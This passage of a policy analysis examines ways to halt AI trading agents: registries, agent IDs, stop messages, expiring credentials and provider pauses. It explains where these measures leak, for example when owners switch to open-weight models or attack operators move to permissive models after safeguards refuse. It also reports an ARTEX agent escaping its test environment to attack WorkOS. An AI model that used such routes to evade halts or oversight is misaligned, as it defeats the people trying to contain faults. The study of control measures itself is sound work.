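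Delisting would matter more if agents chose a new partner for every task. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible future in which agents pass each task to whichever agent has the most suitable skills. They would then need up-to-date listings, and removing an agent could quickly cut off much of its work. But looking up a partner every time takes longer than using a saved address, so agents with regular suppliers would probably skip the lookup.

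A warning would be more useful than a deletion. If agent A looks for agent B and finds no entry, it can't tell whether somebody has stopped B or B never registered. ERC-8004 could carry a warning of sorts through its validation registry, where an agent's owner asks an outside validator to check the agent's work and the validator records a score from 0 to 100. The validator can post a new score later, so it could replace a 100 with a 0 if it found a fault. A's program could check the score before each purchase and refuse to buy from B.

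But A's owner would have to install that check and choose to trust the validator. An agent that ignores a bad score loses at most what it paid for the goods, whereas a stockbroker that ignores a halt risks its licence.

### Identities for agents

Alan Chan and co-authors have proposed more complete identity systems in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). Their IDs would identify a particular instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, and give others information about it. One aim is to make clear whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system.

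One proposal for incident response combines shared channels for reporting harmful actions by agents with rollbacks, which would undo those actions where possible. Reports from many sellers could give agents the shared warning sign they lack. Card networks could offer rollbacks much more easily than the x402 payment protocol could.

If each instance had its own ID, an authority could also halt agents far more selectively than with a key that covers all of a company's agents. If 50 of a company's 1,000 agents were faulty, the authority could revoke those 50 IDs and leave the other 950 running. Sellers would still need to check the IDs often. The owner of a revoked agent could start another instance under a new ID unless the issuer refused to provide one.

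No common issuer exists yet. According to a draft framework published through the IETF (2026), deployments lack a shared baseline for identity, delegation and revocation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the problem gets harder as agents cross organisational boundaries. One organisation can control all its own agents, and several can agree on rules for a shared platform, but the open internet has no central authority to enforce rules.

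### What happened with web certificates

Certificate authorities have been revoking website certificates for decades. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file that links the site's name to a public key and carries the signature of a certificate authority. If a thief steals the site's private key, the owner asks the authority to revoke the certificate. Browsers can check for revocation by downloading a list of revoked certificates or by querying the authority about one certificate at a time.

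The Heartbleed flaw tested this system in April 2014. It could leak private keys from web servers, so the owners of affected sites needed to replace their certificates and revoke the old ones. Zhang and colleagues (2014) found that, three weeks after the flaw became public, owners had yet to replace over 73 per cent of the vulnerable certificates and had yet to revoke over 87 per cent. Revocations also fell sharply at weekends. Owners were this slow even though the flaw was headline news, and until they revoked a certificate, browsers had no revocation to check.

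Revoking a certificate did not guarantee that browsers would reject it either. Liu and colleagues (2015) tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system and found that many didn't check for revocation, including every mobile browser in the test. Browsers that did check often accepted the certificate if they got no response from the authority, a policy called soft failure. An attacker who controlled the connection could therefore block the check and keep using the stolen key.

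Browser makers had a good reason for soft failure. If browsers rejected every certificate they couldn't check, an outage at one authority would make all its customers' websites unreachable. Meunier and Major make the same choice for agents, forbidding a site to discard its saved keys when it can't reach a key directory. Otherwise, one company's outage would revoke its keys everywhere at once.

Browser makers now send lists of revoked certificates directly to browsers, so a browser doesn't have to look up a certificate's status online when it opens a page. They can do this because a few companies supply most browsers. The makers of popular agent software and wallets could send out lists of revoked agents in the same way, but the lists wouldn't reach agents whose owners had written their own software or turned off updates.

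The certificate record is discouraging for a stop order that depends on everybody checking. Agents may do somewhat better, since a program can tolerate the delay of a check before every purchase more easily than a person can. But the reasons for soft failure apply just as much to agents, and a seller that refuses to trade whenever a check can't be completed will lose business to one that trades anyway.

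### What a stop message would need

A stop message would be a direct order to pause, rather than a change in a directory that others might notice later. To work safely, it would need four things:

- **An authenticated sender.** Otherwise anyone could stop a competitor's agents. The agent's ordinary code should check the signature and carry out the order, because a model that obeyed any text telling it to stop would be easy to sabotage.
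- **A scope.** The message has to specify which agents must stop and what they must stop doing. "All agents running version 4.2 of this program must stop buying" would leave other agents alone, provided that agents knew and honestly reported their versions.
- **An expiry.** A halt should end automatically if the sender disappears or loses its key. An expiry also prevents someone from saving an old message and sending it again months later.
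- **A default.** Agents need a rule for what to do when no message arrives. If they carry on, an attacker can defeat the halt by blocking the message. If they stop, any network fault becomes a halt.

The main protocols, A2A and MCP, have no message that a third party could send to stop many agents at once. They let one side ask the other to cancel a task or request, but the cancellation affects only the work between those two.

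*The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026) has the closest design. It proposes a protocol to govern commerce between machines. The issuer signs each stop command, which states its scope, reason and time and has a field for an expiry. The issuer can suspend agents with their work preserved, end their current sessions, or halt them immediately and block new ones. Agents also carry a badge that sellers and payment services must check against a public registry before every connection. If an agent ignored a stop command, the authority could revoke its badge, and sellers and payment services would then refuse the agent and freeze its unsettled payments.

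This would enforce a stop order fairly well among services that join the scheme, because a stopped agent would lose its trading partners. Its scope is more limited, because an issuer can stop only agents beneath it in a hierarchy, such as a company's own agents or those registered in a state. Stopping a fault that had spread among a thousand companies would take a thousand orders, or one from a government above them all. The order's expiry is optional, and the sample command leaves it empty. If services followed the badge-checking rule literally, a registry outage would also stop new trade.

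*The Covenant* is one person's draft with no formal standing at the IETF, and it lapses on 10 December 2026 unless he renews it. Several other drafts contain parts of a stop order:

| Draft | Relevant feature | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Identity Protocol | A proxy allows, denies or holds each action before it reaches a tool | Covers only agents behind such a proxy |
| AITLP | Manages an agent's identity and the stages of its life | Meant for use inside organisations |
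| ERC-8354 | A contract refuses an action without a fresh permission | Covers only actions that go through the contract |
| ERC-8370 | A "cascading freeze" of agents' permissions | Runs on a test network |

The "hold" decision in the IETF's *Agent Identity Protocol* (2026) comes close to a pause, because an action could wait while somebody investigated. No IETF working group has adopted Larsson's *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (2026). The freeze in *ERC-8370* presumably spreads from an agent to others that inherited its permissions, which would help if a faulty agent had delegated its work.

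Even a perfect stop message would be hard to deliver, because no existing channel reaches every agent. Agents might have to pass it to one another. Suppose the fault and the message each start with one agent and double their reach every ten minutes, but the message starts an hour later. The message would stay an hour behind, reaching one agent for every 64 the fault had reached, until the fault ran out of new agents. Agents that regularly checked a known address for new orders would hear sooner, but their owners would have to agree on the address beforehand.

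### Refusing to renew

With short-lived credentials, which the NCSC recommends, an issuer can halt an agent by refusing to renew its credential. Sellers don't have to receive a stop order or contact the issuer, because the expiry time is in the credential itself.

In 2025 certificate authorities and browser makers agreed to cut the maximum life of new web certificates in stages, from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. A 47-day certificate would still expire far too late to stop a fault among agents, but the change shows that large numbers of websites can automate their renewals.

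*ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026) goes further and proposes a separate permission for each action. A program checks the proposed action against the owner's rules and issues a proof that works once and expires. A smart contract refuses to carry out the action without that proof. If the program stopped issuing proofs, the agent could no longer act through that contract once its unused proofs expired.

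The drawback is that an issuer outage can also stop agents from trading, and it does so sooner when credentials are short-lived. Suppose agents renew a ten-minute credential when five minutes remain. If the issuer stops renewing, whether deliberately or because it crashed, the first agents lose their credentials after five minutes and the last after ten. With a 24-hour credential renewed at the halfway point, an outage of up to 12 hours would do no harm, but a halt would take 12 hours to stop the first agents and 24 to stop the last.

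If an issuer had depended on the Amazon database that became unreachable in October 2025, the outage could have stopped every agent using its ten-minute credentials. Backup issuers would reduce this risk, but during a halt they would all have to stop renewing credentials, or agents would switch to one that still renewed them.

Sellers could instead accept expired credentials for an extra hour if the issuer was unreachable, and reject them immediately if the issuer had signed a refusal. This would protect agents from short outages. But it would bring back soft failure, since an attacker could keep a faulty agent trading for that hour by knocking the issuer offline.

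How long a credential lasts could also depend on what it permits. An owner might give an agent permission to pay for ten minutes at a time and permission to read data it had already bought for a day. An outage would then interrupt purchases but let the agent finish its report, and refusing to renew the payment permission would stop its spending within ten minutes.

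## What activity would continue outside every one of these points?

An expiring credential can stop an agent only if its trading partners check for one, and nothing obliges them to. An agent's owner can also avoid most of the companies that could stop it. The hardest agent to stop would run an open-weight model on its owner's machine and take payment in a token such as ether, which has no issuer to freeze it.

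### An agent on an office computer

Suppose agent C sells translations to other agents. Its owner downloaded the model and runs it on a computer in his office. Buyers send ether to an address whose key only he holds.

| Who might try to stop C | Would it work? |
|---|---|
| Card network or bank | No, because C doesn't take cards |
| Stablecoin issuer | No, because C doesn't hold stablecoins |
| Model provider | No, because C doesn't use one |
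| Cloud host | No, because C doesn't rent a machine |
| Agent registry | Partly, but regular buyers have saved C's address |
| Front-end network | Only if C's website uses one |
| Internet provider | Yes, by disconnecting the office |
| The blockchain's validators | On some blockchains, by halting the chain |

Disconnecting an office or halting a blockchain could therefore stop C, but it would also stop people who have nothing to do with C.

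Agents like C seem to do very little of the trade that analysts can see. Only about $200,000 of the x402 payments that Hodge traced were in tokens other than USDC. An agent that took ether directly, without x402, would not appear in those figures.

Agents that are only partly outside these points are probably much more common than agents entirely outside them. A law firm might run an open-weight model on its own server to keep clients' documents private, and still pay for data with USDC or a company card. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to fight off OpenAI's agents. Running a model privately is therefore weak evidence of bad intentions, and a halt that missed privately run agents would sometimes leave useful ones running.

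### How capable are open-weight models?

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short tasks, it did about as well as closed models (whose developers keep the parameters private) from four months earlier.

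AISI also ran longer tests on simulated networks. One of them, a 32-step attack on a company, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The simulated company had nobody defending it, so a real attack would be harder.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research organisation, includes estimates for cyber tasks and for general ability.

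| Source | Ability | Period | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI found that the lag shrank and Epoch found that the general lag grew slightly, but the two organisations use different tests.

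A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when closed models are improving fast. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, compared models on an index of hard tests. GLM-5.2 scored 51, 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that score, but by then the best closed model scored 60. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report from AISI and its American counterpart, also placed the open-weight Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models.

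An agent that buys freight prices doesn't need the best model, though. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. Open-weight models can also do serious damage. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

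A model's parameters have to fit in the memory of the machine that runs it. With a common form of compression, each billion parameters takes about half a gigabyte. Netlas' *Desktop AI Supercomputers and Automated Cyberattacks* describes the DGX Spark, a desktop machine that has 128 gigabytes of memory and can work entirely offline. A model with 70 billion parameters would take up 35 gigabytes of that memory. One with 235 billion, the size of a Qwen3 model that Alibaba released in July 2025, would leave only about 10 gigabytes for everything else. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes, so it would have to run on a server or several desktop machines.

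Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware were a year or less behind the best models. If that still holds, a hobbyist may wait up to a year for abilities that a company with its own servers can have within months.

Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Z.ai could not switch off GLM-5.2 for everybody the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5. AISI adds that anyone who has the parameters can remove the model's safeguards.

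Nobody seems to have counted the agents that run on their owners' hardware, and a machine in an office may not be visible from the internet.

### Counting attack tools

The nearest available counts are of autonomous attack tools, whose control panels are often visible online. These tools use AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Security teams developed many of them to test their own systems, and criminals then adopted them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company Infrawatch tracked 10,848 services running such tools on 8,105 machines. Criminals often combine the tools with open-weight models or with illegally resold access to commercial models.

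The most common tool is ARTEX, which a developer called Autumn-27 published in July 2026. An operator gives it a goal, and its agents plan and carry out the steps. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports the results of daily internet scans, and on most days ARTEX makes up around 70 per cent of the exposed tools. Three other counts of ARTEX alone appear in The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*.

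| Count | Tools | Period in 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrawatch | Several | Reported in November | 8,105 hosts |
| Shadowserver | 15 | 23 November | About 4,200 instances |
| The Hacker News | ARTEX | 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 internet addresses |
| Check Point, in IT-Online | ARTEX | Early November | 1,608 live systems |
| Censys, in Infosecurity Magazine | ARTEX | Early November | 1,465 hosts |

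The Hacker News' figure is the largest for ARTEX because it is a total over almost six months, while the median control panel stayed online for eight days. A panel that moved to a new address also counted twice. Censys found that about 650 of its 1,465 hosts sat in two blocks of identically configured machines, so there may be far fewer operators than hosts.

Many of these installations belong to researchers and security teams. Over two weeks, Shadowserver's decoy machines received traffic from just over 80 addresses running attack tools, a small fraction of the 4,200 installations, though operators can attack from other addresses or choose other targets.

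The counts also include many agents that a model provider could still stop. ARTEX has no model of its own. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* lists Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models it can use. Check Point examined the databases of ten badly secured installations and found mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, though three installations were also set up to use American ones. DeepSeek could cut off customers who use its own service, but not people who run its open-weight models elsewhere. The published findings do not include how many operators ran the models elsewhere, and ten careless operators may not be typical.

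Stolen access is another mixed case. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that used leaked credentials to make millions of requests to AI models. It ran for about 24 hours before somebody revoked the credentials. Amazon found an operation that used stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. A provider could stop such agents by pausing every customer, but a selective pause might miss them because their requests arrive under an honest customer's name.

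Some criminals instead hijack the AI servers that companies run for themselves, as Petri's *Attackers Exploit Exposed Enterprise AI Infrastructure to Power Autonomous Agents* reports. The companies could shut those servers down, but only after noticing that somebody else was using them.

### How much trade would a pause touch?

A pause can stop a larger share of trades than of agents, because a trade stops if either side is paused. Suppose 70 per cent of agents depend on a service that can pause them, all agents trade equally often, and they choose partners at random. A trade continues only if both sides are independent of the service, which is true of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, of trades. The pause therefore stops 91 per cent. If the independent agents trade only with one another, it stops 70 per cent.

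Real trade would probably fall between the two. If independent agents did half their trading with one another, 15 per cent of all trades (0.3 × 0.5) would continue. If all their trading partners depended on the service, every trade would stop.

The extra reach comes from services that either side of a trade may need, such as a model provider. A payment token doesn't have this extra reach, because the buyer and seller use the same one. If 70 per cent of trades use USDC, pausing it initially stops 70 per cent.

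Pausing several services would stop more activity than pausing one, but how much more depends on whether the same agents avoid all of them. If pausing each service alone would stop shares c₁, c₂ and so on of all activity, the share that escapes every pause is at least 1 − (c₁ + c₂ + …), or zero if that number is negative. It is at most the smallest share that escapes any single pause.

| Coverage of each service | Least that could escape | If the escapes are independent | Most that could escape |
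|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | 30% | 42% | 60% |
| 60%, 70% and 80% | 0% | 2.4% | 20% |

If 40, 30 and 20 per cent of agents avoid each of three services respectively, multiplying 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 gives 2.4 per cent that avoid all three. This is right only if avoiding one service makes an agent no more or less likely to avoid the others. A law firm with a private model and a company card might fit that assumption. Someone who runs a private model to avoid control probably also avoids cards and USDC, which pushes the share towards 20 per cent.

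Suppose 5 per cent of agents have owners who avoid all three services on purpose, and the other 95 per cent escape each pause independently at the rates above. About 7.3 per cent of agents would then keep running through a combined halt. More than two-thirds of those would belong to the owners who avoid the services on purpose.

### Does a leaky halt still help?

A halt can contain a fault without stopping every agent. The earlier estimate of how quickly a fault rebounds after a halt assumed that the agents still running spread it at the old rate. That assumption is reasonable if they trade only with one another. If they choose partners at random and the fault passes only through trade, it would spread more slowly because some of their potential partners have stopped.

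If 70 per cent of agents were paused, a fault that had been doubling every 10 minutes would double about every 33 minutes among the rest. Over the next hour, the number of affected agents still running would increase by a factor of about 3.5 instead of 64.

Slower spread also gives owners more time for repairs. To make the fault shrink, they would have to fix each affected agent within about 48 minutes on average, instead of about 14 without the pause. But if the independent agents traded only with one another, the pause would protect the other 70 per cent and give the owners of the independent agents no extra time.

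Independent agents also depend on the rest of the economy. If most of C's customers use commercial models, C loses their orders during a provider's pause even though it is still running. Its owner probably pays his rent and electricity in ordinary money, so he has to sell some ether, usually through an exchange or bank that could refuse him. These pressures take days or weeks to work, so they might discourage a long-running fraud but would come too late for a fault that spreads within an hour.

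Making money outside the usual channels can also be difficult. Check Point studied a campaign against cryptocurrency targets in which agents pursued 292 goals and exchanged 400,791 messages without further instructions. The agents found real weaknesses but earned the attacker nothing, and they sometimes mistook a successful response from a website's software for a successful theft. This is only modestly reassuring, because large campaigns cost a few hundred dollars, so attackers can afford many failures.

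Websites can also defend themselves without knowing which model an agent uses. Attack agents usually leave many traces. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed sign-ins in one password-guessing attack. The UK's NCSC says such tools "trade stealth for speed", which makes them easier to detect, but warns that future ones may be stealthier. It recommends limiting how many requests each account can make and planting decoy files that no honest visitor would open.

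But such defences may be too slow if a person has to approve the response. Microsoft saw an agent go from searching for leaked credentials to stealing data in five minutes. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), says that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a system offline can take an hour.

### Who stays outside, and who leaves

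The most dangerous agents may be the most likely to escape, but all these percentages are calculated as if agents were equally dangerous. In Check Point's ten installations, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was the only model whose safeguards blocked requests, and the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. A single person can do this without a government's help. RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a man in Zhuhai, China, who built an autonomous attack system from a permissive model, an open-source tool and published attack code.

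Accidents can also happen outside these points. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that a security researcher was testing ARTEX when his agent escaped its closed environment and broke into a sales application at the software company WorkOS. But OpenAI could have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had recognised them sooner. A pause would probably cover most accidents among ordinary businesses' agents, but a much smaller share of deliberate attacks.

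ARTEX's developer tried to withdraw it on 8 October 2026, a day after the security company CrowdStrike linked it to an attack on a South Korean finance company. By then people had made more than 12,000 copies of the code on GitHub, where he had published it. An English translation appeared there the same day. The Hacker News counted 8,427 control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. The number of new panels rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week.

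Removing the original ARTEX was not enough to stop it from spreading. By late November, Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. The Hacker News says the takedown backfired, but the figures don't show that, because security companies were publicising ARTEX at the same time, and it might have spread even faster if the original had stayed up.

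A temporary pause gives people less reason to leave than a permanent withdrawal, since they can wait. But repeated pauses could still push agents out. As an illustration, if each halt led 10 per cent of the agents it covers to leave the service for good, each later halt would cover fewer agents unless new ones joined.

| Halts so far | Agents the next halt would cover | Trades it would touch, with random partners |
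|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 91% |
| 5 | 41% | 66% |
| 10 | 24% | 43% |

If the agents that left traded mainly with one another, the figures in the last column would fall faster. Some owners, who unlike stockbrokers have no licence to lose, might also leave before a halt they expected, much as stock traders sell earlier when they expect one (the magnet effect).

Price may not hold many owners back. AISI estimated that, at developers' advertised prices for model access, one of its long tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An owner who wanted to depend on no provider would also have to buy and maintain hardware, which might be worthwhile for a busy agent but not for one that makes a few purchases a day.

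An owner could escape a halt by switching models temporarily. Some businesses already switch to a rival provider's commercial model when theirs fails, and they could keep a small open-weight model as another backup. It would only need to handle a few hours of routine work. Their agents would look fully dependent on a provider until it paused them, so a survey of the models agents use on an ordinary day would overstate how many agents a pause could stop.

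## What would a broad shutdown break?

A halt broad enough to catch agents that switch models or payment systems would also stop agents that people rely on. Nobody has yet halted a large number of trading agents at once, so the best evidence on broad halts comes from governments that cut off the internet.

*Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), a report for the digital-rights group Access Now and its partners, counted 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The rise is small enough that better reporting could explain it. The counts include blocks on single platforms as well as total blackouts. Shutdowns can also affect neighboring countries. When Cameroon cut its connections, people in the Central African Republic lost service too.

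### Two days without phones in Afghanistan

On 15 September 2025 the Taliban authorities began cutting fibre-optic connections in some Afghan provinces, to "prevent vice". At 5 p.m. on 29 September they cut the whole country's network, which also disabled mobile phone service, and restored it 48 hours later. Connectivity fell below 1 per cent of its usual level, according to The New Arab's *UN calls for Taliban to restore internet as Afghanistan goes dark*. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access, puts the whole disruption, including the provincial cuts, at nine and a half days.

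The UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) interviewed 111 people in 32 of the country's 34 provinces for *Out of reach* (2025). Health and aid workers linked at least 11 deaths to the blackout. In Zabul, three children died because their hospital couldn't reach relatives to ask them to bring blood. In Badghis, five malnourished children died on the first night because an understaffed hospital couldn't call in more doctors. These are the workers' own accounts, and some of the patients might have died anyway. But 111 interviews can't have covered every death.

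The blackout also disrupted payments and credit. Bank machines failed, almost all banks closed, and customers with loans due that day couldn't repay them. Shopkeepers who normally sold on credit refused to. The authorities gave no reason for it, and rumours spread of a coup or an American landing. People who had money rushed to buy flour and oil. A week after service returned, one hotel manager still had no guests.

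A halt on agents' payments should do much less harm than the Afghan blackout, because people would still have phones and could place urgent orders themselves. The blackout is more useful as evidence of how hard it is to predict what a shutdown will disrupt, since few people planning one would have thought of the relatives who fetch blood.

### Iran's longer blackout

Iran cut off the internet during mass protests in January 2026, and again after the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. The second blackout lasted 2,093 hours, or about 87 days (Dovhaniuk, 2026, *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions*). Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026) reports that some people in Tehran paid around $7.50 for a gigabyte of data during the shutdown, about 100 times the price afterwards, when 30 gigabytes cost $2.25. The authorities quietly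 kept full access for elites during the shutdown.

When service came back, Iran regained about 86 per cent of its earlier connectivity but only around 40 per cent of its earlier traffic. Slow connections and continued filtering caused part of the gap. Some users had probably left too, since freelancers had sold their equipment or changed jobs during the shutdown.

Bitcoin payments recovered long before ordinary traffic did. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that bitcoin activity rose from roughly 20 per cent of its usual level at the start of the second blackout to more than 75 per cent by the end. Internet traffic stayed below 1 per cent for most of that time. The data can't show whether ordinary households could reach their wallets, and a few companies with privileged access might account for much of the activity. But a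 blockchain payment is a very short message, so even a poor connection is enough to send one. Cutting agents' connections to stop them could block most honest work while still letting payments through.

### Why cost estimates differ

Most published estimates of the cost of an internet shutdown start with the size of a country's economy and scale it by the shutdown's length and the number of people affected. Advocacy Assembly's *Unveiling the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns* traces this approach to a 2016 report from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, which examined 81 shutdowns. NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, builds on the approach in its *Cost of Shutdown Tool*, which it says gives "rough estimates". The tool produced the Iran figure in Iran International's *Iran internet blackout at 48 days, NetBlocks cites $1.8 billion economic hit* (2026) and the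 worldwide total in Top10VPN's *Government Internet Shutdowns Cost $19.7B in 2025* (2026). Top10VPN reviews software for getting around internet blocks, so it has some interest in reporting a large number.

Internet Society (2025) instead uses a statistical model that first predicts shutdowns from conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns, then estimates how the predicted shutdowns affect national output. This is meant to separate the effect of a shutdown from that of the unrest that prompted it. It works only if elections don't affect output except through shutdowns, which is doubtful because governments often spend more before elections.

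*Free Discontinuity Regression* (Gunsilius and Van Dijcke, 2023) studied a one-day internet shutdown that the Indian state of Rajasthan imposed in 2021 to prevent cheating in an exam. It used anonymised phone data to compare activity around shops and other businesses on either side of the shutdown's boundary.

| Source | What it covers | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Iran International, citing NetBlocks | Iran, first 48 days of the second blackout | $1.8 billion, or $37.5 million a day |
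| Dovhaniuk | Iran | Over $6 million a day |
| Top10VPN | All government shutdowns in 2025 | $19.7 billion |
| Internet Society | Worked example: ten days across India in 2021 | $83 million, or $8.3 million a day |
| Gunsilius and Van Dijcke | One day in Rajasthan, near the boundary | 25–35% of economic activity |

The two Iranian figures differ by a factor of about six. Iran's communications minister had earlier given a figure of $35.7 million a day for the whole economy, close to NetBlocks' estimate, so the lower figure may cover only online businesses.

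The Indian figures are even further apart. The Internet Society's $83 million is about 0.03 per cent of what India produces in ten days. The gap is partly due to an odd step in the formula, which multiplies the loss by the share of that year's shutdowns that were national or regional (35 per cent in the example). The estimated loss from the same ten-day blackout would therefore be lower in a year when India also blocked more individual apps. The Rajasthan figure may be too high, because people near the boundary could cross it to shop, lowering activity on one side and raising it on the other.

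None of these methods puts a value on a death in a hospital. They may also count a purchase as lost when the buyer only postponed it. Nobody has the basic data these methods would need for agents, such as how much business agents do and how much of it can wait.

### Did the blackouts work?

Governments usually say that shutdowns keep order, and studies disagree on whether they do. *A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests* (Ruohonen, 2021) compared countries and found that shutdowns tended to go with fewer protests. *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) studied India and found that shutdowns went with more violent protest. The link to more peaceful protest was much less clear. Rydzak suggests that peaceful protest needs more coordination, so people who can't communicate turn to violence instead. But governments cut the internet when they expect trouble, so the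 violence might have happened anyway.

Shutdowns may not always be intended to keep order. Miner (2025), in *Strategic disruptions*, found that the pattern of Indian shutdowns is consistent with targeting political opponents, although officials present them as impartial responses to security threats.

Owners of faulty agents need to coordinate a repair, but a halt that cut the agents off from the internet would also stop owners from sending them a corrected version. Blocking the agents' purchases while leaving their connections to their owners open would avoid this problem.

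### A fish order, halted halfway

Suppose a restaurant's agent pays a wholesaler's agent $100 for fish. The wholesaler's agent pays a fishing company's agent $80 for the fish. The fishing company's agent should then pay a courier's agent $15 to deliver it, but a halt stops all payments before it can.

| Agent | Money so far | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | −$100 | Nothing |
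| Wholesaler | +$20 | Get the fish to the restaurant |
| Fishing company | +$80 | Hand over the fish and pay the courier $15 |
| Courier | $0 | Deliver, with a van it has reserved |

A 15-minute halt doesn't disrupt dinner, but if the halt lasts two days, the fish spoils and the restaurant wants its $100 back. The wholesaler has only $20 left from the order, so it must wait for a refund from the fishing company or pay the other $80 itself. If the original payments were made in an irreversible stablecoin, each refund is a new payment, which the halt also blocks.

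Completing this order would take one more payment, and undoing it would take two. In general, if a chain has *n* payments and the halt comes after *k* of them, completing it takes *n* − *k* more payments and undoing it takes *k*. Undoing is therefore simpler early in a chain and completing is simpler later, at least if the goods are still worth having.

Linked trades can go wrong even faster. Suppose an agent buys ether for $3,000 in one market, intending to sell it immediately for $3,010 in another. If a halt falls between the two trades and the price drops 5 per cent, the agent loses $150 instead of making $10. On a single blockchain, a smart contract can combine the trades so that either both happen or neither does, but it can't do this for physical goods such as fish.

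An agent may also not know how far a payment got. As Gulf News notes, a business that stops an agent would have to check whether the agent's last payment was pending, had completed or could still be cancelled. If the restaurant's agent assumed its payment had failed and signed another, it could pay twice. With USDC, it could safely resubmit the same signed authorisation, because each one works only once. If the authorisation had expired, the agent would need to check the blockchain for the first payment before signing another authorisation.

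### Which agents can't safely stop?

An agent can stop safely if doing nothing leaves things roughly as they were. If Agent A stopped, its market report would just be late. But if an agent that buys electricity for a cold store every hour stopped, the food would start to warm up. An agent that reorders a hospital's medicines when stocks run low can't stop safely either, though the hospital would probably have a few days' supply. Nor can a security agent that watches for intruders, since the intruders may carry on.

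Borrowers' agents also need to keep repaying loans, which some lending contracts allow even while paused.

People can take over some of this work. During the Afghan blackout, police sent messages by motorcycle, and a woman who sells dairy products hired taxis to reach her shopkeepers. She made no profit, but the milk didn't spoil. A business could prepare for a shutdown by keeping a list of suppliers' phone numbers and authorizing someone to order from them. Taking over by hand would be much harder at a firm whose agents place thousands of orders an hour.

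### Exemptions and the escape problem

A shutdown could exempt essential services, but exemptions seem to go at least partly to whoever has influence. During the provincial cuts, the Taliban reconnected some users before others. UNAMA's examples of those users are government offices, consulates, banks, commercial centres and UN offices, but not hospitals. Iran's elites also kept their access.

Even a fair list of exemptions would be hard to write, because an essential service also needs its suppliers to keep running. The hospital in Zabul would have gained little from a working phone if the children's relatives had none. Suppose 2 per cent of agents are essential and each depends on ten others that no other essential agent uses. Exempting the essential agents and those they depend on would leave 22 per cent of agents running.

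Every exemption is also a way to escape the halt. A thief could use a stolen key from an exempt agent or register a fake pharmacy to get an exemption. If a faulty instruction reached the exempt agents before the halt, it could keep spreading among them, and the agents that most need to work properly would be the ones still acting on it.

This is a good argument against exempting whole companies, or agents that simply claim to be essential, but a weaker one against exempting particular orders. A hospital could arrange in advance that, during a halt, ordinary software would reorder last week's medicines from the same suppliers, up to a fixed amount. The software would accept no instructions from other agents, so a fault couldn't spread through it. Anyone who took control of it could only order more medicine for the hospital. The hospital would still have to handle unusual needs by phone.

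### Letting open orders finish

Blocking only new commitments would strand fewer people. Visa could come close to this by issuing no new payment credentials while honouring the old ones. x402 facilitators would find this harder, because the payer chooses the start and end times in a signed authorisation and could backdate them.

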